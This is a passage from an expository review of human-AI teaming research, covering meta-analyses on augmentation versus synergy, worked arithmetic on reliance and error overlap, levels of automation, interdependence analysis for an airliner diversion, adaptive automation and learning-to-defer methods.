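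Most studies take place in a single session, so little is known about how long these benefits last. De Jong warns that people may learn to answer a reflective prompt without thinking, as they do with repeated security warnings. Someone made to wait 30 seconds could spend the time reading email. Even if the prompts keep working, people may come to depend on them and stop questioning advice that comes without one. The effect of training with failures might also fade, as months of correct advice outweigh a few errors seen at the start.

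Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forms of forcing only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which would save time and might slow habituation. The right help may also depend on the user, since an expert may find withheld advice tedious while a novice may need the practice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes software that learns from earlier trials which kind of help to give, with separate policies for people with a high and a low need for cognition. But a system that adapts to its users has to assess them, and de Jong points out that this takes away some of professionals' control over their own development.

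De Jong also doubts that employers will accept the delay. Many buy AI tools to handle more cases, and a competing product can offer the same advice without the wait. Employers see the lost time every day but may never learn about the errors the delay prevented.

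## When does a person with a machine beat either alone?

A design can reduce over-reliance and still leave the team less accurate than the machine. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, people using the forcing designs did better than people without AI but worse than the AI alone. These teams showed augmentation but not synergy, which is also the average pattern in published experiments.

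### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so they gave 370 effect sizes. The table shows the averages as Hedges' *g*, with 95% confidence intervals.

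| Comparison | *g* | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy when people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

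If scores follow a normal curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that augmentation is an easy standard when the AI is more accurate than people, because people can meet it just by following the AI's advice. The 0.64 estimate may also be too high, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing augmentation were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy, and the synergy estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when they left out any one experiment or paper.

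Results for synergy varied widely around the average, and sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation between effect sizes. The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better alone, and on the type of task. In decision tasks people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to establish that those teams achieved synergy, but the difference between the two types of task was significant (*p* = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks need both ideas, which people may supply better, and routine filling-in, which AI does well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

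Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference to synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers pay less attention to both. That may go too far, because Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same papers and found that explanations were associated with better results where people also had outcome feedback.

### Birds and hotel reviews

Cabrera, Perer and Hong show how much the result can depend on the task. They used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%. Together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they reached 90%.

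Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments did not test this directly, and a simpler reason probably contributes to the overall split. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. If that person ignored the AI, the team would do only as well as the person alone, so it would match its better member when the person was better and fall short by the full difference when the AI was better. Ignoring the AI can't explain the bird result, though, because those teams beat people alone by nine percentage points.

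### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a person and a machine each judge 100 cases with two possible answers. Both are right in 60 cases, only the machine in 20, only the person in 10 and neither in 10. The machine alone scores 80 and the person alone scores 70. If the team always keeps the answer when the two agree, it can't score more than 90.

The team's result depends on the 30 cases where exactly one of them is right. If it picks the right party in a share *s* of these, its score is

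60 + 30*s*

The team beats the machine's 80 only if *s* is more than two thirds. Always siding with the machine gives two thirds, so the person has to choose better than that rule to improve the result. Each time the person overrules the machine, the team gains a case if the person is right and loses one if the person is wrong, and there are twice as many chances to lose a case as to gain one.

People often choose less well than this. In the datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues analysed, people accepted 34% of the AI's correct contradictions and resisted 80% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the team would score 60 + 6.8 + 8, or about 75. This is five more than the person alone and five fewer than the machine alone, which is augmentation without synergy, as in the meta-analysis. Most of the lost cases would come from rejecting correct advice.

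The two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues fit this arithmetic too. If people and the AI erred independently, exactly one of them was right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. The team had to choose the right one in 69% of those cases to match the AI, and did so in about 60%. In the bird task, the team had to choose correctly in 61% of such cases to match the person, and did so in about 86%. The true figures depend on how often people and the AI made the same mistakes, but the difference between the tasks is large.

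### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A team can fall short of its best possible performance because the person follows the machine too often or too rarely, or follows it in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two problems. They define the reliance level as the probability that the final choice is the AI's answer when the person and the AI disagree, and compare it with that of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each party is to be right in each case.

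If the details of a case always reveal which party is right, the ideal decision-maker follows the machine in 20 of the 30 disagreements and scores 90. A real operator might follow it in 24, when the machine is right in 17 of them and wrong in 7. The operator correctly keeps their own answer in three of the other six, so the score is 60 + 17 + 3 = 80.

Someone who also followed the machine 24 times, but in the best possible cases, would score 86. The operator therefore loses 4 points by following the machine too often and 6 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the most a team could gain over its better member, here 90 − 80 = 10. This gives a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 0.6.

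Counting accepted errors can hide this distinction. It also weighs close calls and clear mistakes equally, while this measure gives little weight to a choice between two parties who are about equally likely to be right.

When Guo and colleagues re-analysed the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they found that people followed the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making these people more sceptical in general would have helped little. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss (the loss from following advice too often or too rarely) but a slightly higher discrimination loss (the loss from following it in the wrong cases). Answering first seems to have brought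 them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them see when the AI was right.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much an ideal decision-maker could have known. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated nearly every case as unique, which in effect gave the ideal decision-maker the correct answer in hindsight and made real people look worse than they should. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and report that their conclusions held.

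### Why differing errors matter

What the team can achieve depends on how often the person and the machine are wrong in the same cases, as well as on how accurate each is. In the table, the machine's accuracy stays at 80 and the person's at 70, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

| | Only the machine right | Only the person right | Neither right | Ceiling | Share of right picks needed to beat the machine |
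|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors overlap completely | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Impossible |
| The earlier example | 20 | 10 | 10 | 90 | More than 67% |
| Errors never coincide | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 | More than 60% |

If the person is wrong whenever the machine is wrong, even choosing perfectly between their answers can't beat the machine alone. A less accurate machine could be a better partner if it made different mistakes from the person.

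Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured this overlap in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition systems, each trained to varying degrees on the distorted pictures, classified the same photographs. The people never saw the machines' answers. A statistical model combined the answers of two people, two machines, or one of each.

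The underlying scores of a person and a machine had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. To see why this matters, let *d* be how clearly someone's scores separate the right category from the wrong ones, relative to the noise in those scores. If the noise is equal, the strength of a combined pair is

*r* = √[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*ρd*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *ρ*²)]

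where *ρ* is the correlation. Two people who each have a strength of 1 reach about 1.08 together at a correlation of 0.7. A person and an equally strong machine reach about 1.20 at a correlation of 0.4. Even a machine with a strength of only 0.8 brings the pair to 1.09, slightly more than a second person would.

Steyvers and colleagues found that a person paired with a machine beat both two people and two machines only within a fairly narrow range of differences in accuracy. Beating both kinds of pair is a different standard from synergy. If errors have a correlation of 0.4 between person and machine and 0.7 between two people or two machines, the formula requires the weaker member to have at least about 79% of the stronger one's strength. If the person's and machine's errors were uncorrelated, 42% would be enough.

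Confidence ratings, which are easy to collect from people, also improved the combinations because they show which member is surer in a given case. On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their chosen categories. Adding both members' confidence and correcting for their typical mistakes raised this to 74.8%.

An ideal combination of this kind never does worse than its better member, since it can give the weaker one no weight. The losses in the meta-analysis therefore don't mean that people had nothing to add. But Steyvers and colleagues fitted their model to photographs with known answers, and few people at work have comparable evidence about when to trust themselves. People who see the machine's advice before answering may also shift their answers towards it, and those answers then add less independent information.

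### What stronger machines change

Most of the AI in the 2020–2023 experiments was older than today's generative models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022 and 2023 experiments alone showed no overall effect on synergy, positive or negative, which might have suggested that teams were improving.

A newer analysis does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and used almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). The 171 effect sizes that could test synergy averaged −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the result doesn't show that the losses have grown. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain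 errors. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those studies may explain this.

Synergy may become harder to achieve as machines improve. Suppose the machine in the earlier example becomes right in 95 cases, while the person still scores 70 and is right in three of the machine's five errors. The machine alone is then right in 28 cases and the person alone in three. To beat the machine, the team must pick the right party in more than 90% of these 31 cases, and it can gain at most three cases. If people accepted and rejected the machine's advice at the rates that Berger, Analytis and colleagues found, the team would score about 79. Augmentation would grow from 5 to 9 points, but the shortfall against the machine would grow from 5 to 16. People would probably follow a better machine more often, but this would only bring the team's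 score closer to the machine's 95.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, a team can beat both members only when the AI is strong enough to help but not so strong that it would do better alone. This range of AI strength shrinks as the person's and the AI's information overlaps more.

Recent forecasting results fit this account. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, combining human and model predictions, by averaging or other methods, did not improve on the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so people working with the model might have done better or worse. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models' errors on several forecasting benchmarks do not differ from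 people's in the way synergy requires, and that prompting the models to err differently had limited success.

Accuracy is not always the right measure, however. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. In the last example, a person who correctly overruled the machine in two cases and wrongly overruled it in ten would lower the score from 95 to 87. Including that person would still be worthwhile if each of the two errors they prevented would have done more than five times as much harm as each of the ten they introduced.

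### What participants could have known

An experiment can show that a team did worse than the machine without showing that the person decided badly. Taking an umbrella when the forecast gives a high chance of rain is sensible even if it stays dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a decision biased only if the participant had enough information, in principle, to work out the best choice.

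The main example is an imagined experiment in which people decide whether to book flights using an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. They also see a confidence score, but aren't told whether it reflects the AI's prediction or only the flight's details. Even a perfectly rational participant could not work out the chance of a delay from this information. People who follow wrong predictions may simply have guessed differently about what they weren't told.

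Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The 39 studies that had a correct answer to judge people against all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of these gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to support such conclusions. In 25 studies, the researchers paid participants by a different rule from the one they used to judge answers, for example by paying everyone the same amount. Participants could then reasonably have aimed at something other than accuracy, such as finishing quickly.

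The objection doesn't affect the main results of the meta-analysis, which compare scores and don't depend on why people chose as they did. Differences between randomly assigned groups are also still evidence of how a design affected accuracy. But these results don't show that people would still do worse than the machine if they knew how reliable it was in each kind of case. Rates of over-reliance still measure how often people accepted wrong advice, but they aren't always evidence of poor judgement. A person who is right 60% of the time chooses well by following a machine that is right 90% of the time, but will still accept some wrong answers.

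Claims of bias are strongest where participants could have found the error. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always accurate, so following an instruction that a gauge contradicted was clearly a mistake. People in the vehicle and maze experiments could also have found each error. The claims are weaker where people had to guess how often the AI was wrong. Many people have to guess this at work too, so the experiments may still predict their behaviour. But an employer could tell them the error rates and test whether they then do better than the machine alone.

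## Which parts of a task should stay with people?

In most experiments on human-machine teams, the person and the machine each make the whole decision, and the team uses one of the two answers. Designers can instead give some parts of the task to the machine and the rest to the person, but they need a way to decide who should do what.

### From lists to levels and stages

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at fast, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. A designer could give each part of a task to whichever did it better.

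This method needs a lot of data on how well people perform particular tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote and agree with Price, who wrote in a 1985 review that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will".

A list of this kind also leaves out how automation changes the person's remaining work. Suppose a machine takes over a pilot's fuel calculations because it makes fewer mistakes. The pilot now has to enter the figures correctly, notice when a result looks implausible and, with less practice than before, do the sums by hand if the system fails. None of these jobs existed when the designer compared the pilot with the machine. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants, and Dekker and Woods made it a central objection to Fitts's approach in 2002.

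In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, replaced the either-or choice between person and computer with a ten-level scale. At the lower levels, the computer only suggests options. Further up, it acts if the person approves, or unless the person vetoes it in time. At the top, it decides and acts alone. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes the hope that intermediate levels would keep operators involved and so more aware of what was happening.

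In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that a machine can help at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital could fully automate diagnosis and still leave treatment to a doctor. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages.

Real systems don't always fit such a scale. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy. The airlines found that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. They revised their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

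### What more automation does

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of 1 means a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time. Tau measures how consistent a relationship is but not how large the differences are.

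| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

People performed better with more automation as long as it worked, but worse when they suddenly had to take over. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence is weaker for workload, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and for situation awareness, where it narrowly reached significance. Some experiments did not measure awareness directly, so the researchers counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs that people had lost awareness.

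Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped choose or carry out an action. Tau in these experiments was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation and are therefore readier to take over. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and acting wherever a takeover would matter.

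This boundary between analysing and choosing has become influential, but the evidence for it is thin. Judging by their individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the group of Dietrich Manzey, who helped carry out the meta-analysis.

An experiment on simulated weapons targeting offers some indirect support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, then either the computer or the pilot released the weapon. Pilots who kept control of the release responded faster on a separate monitoring task. Releasing the weapon themselves may have kept them more alert, but the experiment doesn't show how well they would have coped if the computer had failed.

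Even if automation makes failures worse, it can still be worth having. Let *p* be the share of cases in which it fails, *G* the gain from more automation when it works and *L* the extra loss when it fails. More automation pays off when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

Suppose extra automation raises the number of correct decisions per 100 from 85 to 89 when it works, and lowers that number from 80 to 40 when it fails. The gain *G* is 4 and the loss *L* is 40, so the extra automation has a net benefit if it fails in fewer than about 9% of cases. If each error during a failure does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit drops to about 1%.

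### Does the trade-off apply to professionals?

Only four of the 18 experiments tested people other than students, and Jamieson and Skraaning looked at these separately. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no clear difference in the other two. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may hold for simple laboratory tasks but see little reason to design complex workplaces around it.

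Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) later tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they report that the crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the effect predicts. More automation did not lower the crews' workload, nor did it harm their performance when something failed.

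However, the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automated aid itself, and in this experiment a valve in the plant failed. Wickens and colleagues point out that the software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working, and that a more automated aid might well help people deal with a faulty valve. They also object that the situation awareness questionnaire covered which readings were important but not what those readings were. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and it may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The crews reported more problems with being "out of the loop" when automation was higher.

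These objections are convincing, but the trade-off remains untested among nuclear crews. For now, designers of complex workplaces can't assume that it does or doesn't apply to experts. They can test their own systems, provided that the test includes a failure of the aid as well as of the equipment.

### Can transparency remove the trade-off?

If people lose track of a situation because the machine makes the choices, showing them its reasoning might keep them informed. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the way displays presented the automation affected the trade-off, though they had too few experiments to rule out an effect.

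The nuclear experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* give some reason to doubt that transparency helps operators keep track when they most need it to. It stopped helping when a single agent ran the whole plant start-up. In the vehicle experiments, transparency mainly led people to accept more correct recommendations, which adds to the gains from automation when it works but does little to protect people when it fails.

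A display also can't replace practice. After a year of watching a system choose routes, a pilot may understand each choice and still be slow to make one alone. A proper test would vary both transparency and the degree of automation, then make the automation fail without warning.

### Working out who depends on whom

Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed coactive design, in which designers start by working out how the person and the machine will depend on each other, rather than by choosing a level of automation. In their procedure, interdependence analysis, designers first break the task into subtasks and list what each one requires, such as a piece of information or a skill.

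For each subtask, the designers judge whether each team member could do it alone, could do it but not always reliably, could contribute but would need help, or could not do it at all. Then, for each possible performer, they judge whether the others could provide essential help or make the work more reliable or faster.

The answers lead to three kinds of design requirement, covering what other team members must be able to see (observability), anticipate (predictability) and change (directability). For example, a person who is to catch a machine's errors must be able to see and correct the relevant data. If the machine is to catch the person's errors, it must have access to the person's plan.

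Suppose a passenger on an airliner develops chest pains 80 minutes from the destination. Airport A is 25 minutes away but has a strong crosswind and only a small hospital nearby. Airport B is 40 minutes away, with calm weather and a specialist heart unit. Airport C is 20 minutes away, but its runway is too short. The table shows how an interdependence analysis might divide the work between the pilots and a planning system.

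| Subtask | Who does it | How the other helps | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to divert | Pilots | System shows flying times | Options available before the pilots commit to diverting |
| Collect weather and runway reports | System | Pilots check doubtful reports by radio | Source and age of each report, and a way to correct it |
| Rule out unsuitable airports | System | Pilots question surprising exclusions | A reason for each exclusion |
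| Calculate fuel and landing margins | System | Pilots compare them with rough estimates | Visible inputs that pilots can change |
| Weigh the passenger's needs against the landing risk | Pilots | System compares airports side by side | A way to set priorities and see their effect |
| Choose the airport | Pilots | System warns if the choice breaks a limit | A warning that names the limit |
| Fly the new route | System | Pilots monitor and can take over | Advance notice of turns and descents |
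| Watch for changes | System | Pilots decide whether to change the plan | Alerts for changes that affect the choice |

The pilots should decide whether to divert and where to go. They can ask the cabin crew, and perhaps a doctor on board, how ill the passenger is, and the system doesn't have this information. Someone also has to decide how much extra landing risk to accept for everyone on board to save one passenger 15 minutes, and better calculations can't settle that.

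The system should rule out airport C and calculate the margins at A and B, because it can do this quickly and without losing track. But if B's runway closed an hour ago and the system's latest report is three hours old, it will present B as a good choice. The pilots can catch this error only if they can see the report's age and have time to call the airport. In turn, the system can warn the pilots if they choose A because it is closer and the crosswind then rises above the aircraft's limit.

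It's less clear whether the system should recommend an airport. The boundary that Onnasch and colleagues identified suggests that it should only compare them. But in the vehicle task, recommendations improved people's choices overall even though some were wrong. The aid in that task normally had the information it needed, whereas this system lacks information about how ill the passenger is. As a reasonable compromise, the pilots could set their priorities first and the system could then rank the airports accordingly. If the crew also had to deal with smoke in the cockpit, an immediate recommendation might be worth the risk.

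An interdependence analysis relies on the designers' judgements about what people and machines can do. It identifies where one could check the other, but not whether the check will happen. Pilots who have seen hundreds of accurate runway reports may stop looking at how old each report is. Before relying on a check like this, designers would have to test it with crews, including cases in which the report is wrong.

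### Rules for designing joint work

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer 14 rules of thumb for systems that share work with people. They drew the rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them twice after 21 practitioners tried them. Many match the needs in the table. For example, people should be able to predict what the automation will do next, see which mode it is in and take full control of it.

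One of their rules is to use the least assertive technology that will do the job. Their scale of assertiveness runs from showing nothing, through displaying, highlighting and recommending, to interrupting people, stopping their work and taking control. In the diversion example, the side-by-side comparison only displays information, but ruling out airport C is moderately assertive because the system has removed an option. If the system ruled out C because of an incorrect runway length, the pilots might never consider the nearest airport. This is a good reason to leave C on the screen with an explanation.

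Jalaeian and colleagues also advise designers not to give people so much work that they have to rely on the automation, a rule that the table leaves out. An interdependence analysis can make each check look manageable on its own, but the pilots have to fit them all in. Five two-minute checks would take ten of the 25 minutes it takes to reach airport A, when the pilots also have to fly the aircraft, talk to controllers and prepare to land. Designers may have to drop the less important checks or give them to someone on the ground.

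Jalaeian and colleagues also insist that automation must defer to people. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The crashes are strong evidence against automation that pilots can't override, but the rule needs exceptions. If both pilots lost consciousness, for example, the passengers would be safer with a system that could land the aircraft without permission. Jalaeian and colleagues say that their rules still need empirical testing, so designers can use them to find possible problems but not to show that a design is safe.

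### Shifting work as workload changes

The best division of a task may change while people are doing it. Pilots with little to do can collect weather reports themselves and stay involved, but in an emergency they may need the system to do it. Adaptive automation transfers work between the person and the machine automatically, for example when the system estimates that the person is overloaded, while adaptable automation lets the person decide when to transfer it.

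In *Teaming With Technology*, Jessica Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies and reported that these arrangements reduced workload (*g* = 0.50), improved performance (*g* = 0.35) and improved safety-related measures such as recovery from failures (*g* = 0.30). These figures are rough at best, because all three 95% intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate, which is unlikely for three measures from different sets of studies. Johnson also pooled comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual work, so some of the benefit may come from having automation at all rather than from shifting the work.

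The results also depended on what triggered a transfer. Johnson found the largest benefits when systems responded to the operator's state, such as signs of overload, and the smallest when they responded to a drop in performance. An operator who has made a small mistake and is already correcting it may resent a machine that takes over, or worry that it will do so again. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, though that was one of Bainbridge's main concerns.

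Operators may cope better with the transfer of a task if they have agreed to it. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 US Army aviators, who did four tasks at once in a simulation, including keeping a marker on target and answering radio calls. When a model of their workload indicated that they needed help, the system either took over a task or let them decide whether to hand it over. Aviators who could decide understood the situation better. However, one analysis in the same report links forced transfers to better understanding, so the result needs repeating.

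Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary transfers led to better-judged trust, partly because aviators spent less time looking at tasks they had handed over. But complacent operators also look less at automated tasks. To distinguish well-judged trust from complacency, researchers would have to check whether the aviators noticed the automation's mistakes.

The experiment is also more evidence against relying on transparency. When the display showed what the automation was doing and why, aviators had a higher workload, understood the situation less well and were worse at predicting what would happen next. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing these details only when pilots ask for them. That would reduce workload, but in the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, people who could choose when to see the machine's reasoning were no better at telling good advice from bad.

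Asking for consent also takes attention when people have the least to spare. In the diversion example, the pilots could agree before the flight that the system would collect all reports during any emergency. They would then know what it would do, and wouldn't have to answer another question while the passenger's condition worsened.

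## Can each case go to whoever is more likely to be right?

Designers can divide work by case as well as by subtask. The machine decides the cases it is likely to get right and hands the others to a person, which researchers call deferral. Deferral works only if the designer can predict which cases the person would handle better, and if people do as well on those cases as the designer expects.

### When a handover pays

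Suppose the machine has a probability *m* of being right about a case and the person has a probability *h*. An error costs *L*, and the person's time costs *c*. If the machine decides, the expected loss is (1 − *m*) × *L*. If the person decides, it is (1 − *h*) × *L* + *c*. A handover therefore pays when

(1 − *m*) × *L* > (1 − *h*) × *L* + *c*

which is the same as

*h* − *m* > *c* / *L*

Suppose an error means a loss of 100, a handover means a loss of 8 and the person is right 75% of the time. The expected loss from giving the person the case is then 25 + 8 = 33. If the machine is right 70% of the time, its expected loss is only 30, so it should keep the case even though the person is more accurate. If the machine is right 60% of the time, its expected loss is 40, and handing the case over reduces that by 7. The two options break even when the machine is right 67% of the time.

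Both probabilities have to describe the case in question, because cases that are hard for the machine may also be hard for the person. Suppose the machine is right about 60% of blurred scans, while the person is right about 75% of all scans but only 65% of blurred ones. Handing over a blurred scan then costs 35 + 8 = 43 on average, compared with 40 for leaving it to the machine. A designer who used the person's overall average would hand over the blurred scans and lose money on average.

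When some errors do more harm than others, handing a case to a human can reduce the expected harm even if the machine is nearly always right. Suppose a missed cancer counts as a loss of 1,000 and a needless recall as a loss of 100, and the machine estimates a 5% chance of cancer. Clearing the patient has an expected loss of 50, and recalling her has one of 95. A radiologist who misses 40% of cancers and needlessly recalls 2% of healthy women would have an expected loss of about 22, or 30 including the loss from the handover itself. The radiologist should therefore read the scan, even though the machine would be right 95% of the time if it cleared such patients.

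### Learning to defer

In practice, designers have to estimate these probabilities from past cases. The simplest method, which goes back to work by Chow in 1970, gives the person every case on which the machine's confidence is below a threshold, whether or not the person would do any better.

In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, a method that also takes account of the person's strengths and weaknesses. For example, a machine may be unsure about both blurred scans and unusual tumours, while the person is poor at judging blurred scans but good at judging unusual tumours. A confidence threshold would hand over both, but a system trained on the person's past decisions can learn to hand over only the unusual tumours. In their experiments, learning to defer was more accurate than a confidence threshold at the same rate of handover. Its best versions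 also did better than either the decision-maker or an ordinary classifier alone.

Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), showed how to train such a system from a sample of an expert's decisions. The system has a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to hand the case over. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out the training problem by treating a handover as one more possible answer. A system that sorts pictures into ten categories would thus have 11 options. Choosing a wrong category costs 1, and choosing the eleventh option costs

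*α* × *e* + *β*

where *e* is 1 if the expert got that case wrong and 0 otherwise. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.08, these are the costs in the first example divided by 100. Training reduces the total cost over many past cases, so the system learns to hand over the kinds of case where the expert's advantage is more than eight percentage points. Nobody has to estimate *m* and *h* separately.

The number of errors is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps, and the usual training methods require a quantity that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute and proved that the substitute is "consistent", meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it gives the same rule as minimising the number of errors.

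These methods assume that people will do as well on the cases they receive as they did on similar cases in the past. But the past decisions often come from people who did not know a machine would choose their cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, point out that this earlier work did not model how a handover affects the person's accuracy.

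### Four more right answers in 952

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested deferral on a much wider range of tasks than most earlier studies. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered specialist knowledge, factual claims, long texts and detecting deception. More than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, answered them separately. The researchers used the AI's most common answer from 20 attempts and the majority answer from three people.

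The researchers left out 300 questions from a source on which the AI was right 98.3% of the time, since people could add almost nothing to its answers. They used 40% of the other 1,586 questions to set rules for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, and the remaining 952 to test those rules. On the test questions, people were right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. Choosing between them with the best rules gave the right answer 69.3% of the time.

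That is a gain of four questions out of 952. Three were factual questions that people could look up on the web and one was a graduate-level science question, according to the results for each source. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The overall scores imply that only the AI was right on about three times as many questions. A rule that handed too many questions to people would therefore soon have lost more correct answers than it gained.

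At the prices in the first example, the small gain might have cost more than it saved. Making 0.4 fewer errors per 100 questions would save about 40. The rules sent between one and seven of every 100 questions to people. With three people answering each question at 8 per answer, that would cost between 24 and 168.

### Why the AI's confidence did not help

Xu and colleagues asked the AI to state its confidence in each answer, then adjusted these figures to match its actual accuracy more closely. The adjusted confidence was still similar for right and wrong answers. Even a perfectly calibrated AI can have this problem. If it is right 69% of the time and always states 69% confidence, its confidence can't be used to decide which cases to hand over.

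On the deception questions, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The researchers examined a test set of 122 questions on which the AI was least confident for each source, and 17 of these were about deception. The AI got 14 of the 17 right, a slightly higher share than on the deception questions as a whole.

On other questions, the AI did tend to be wrong when its confidence was low, but people were often wrong too. On the full set of 122 questions, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people 35.2%. People did better on the web-search questions, answering nine of 20 correctly to the AI's six, which matches the three extra correct answers gained by routing there.

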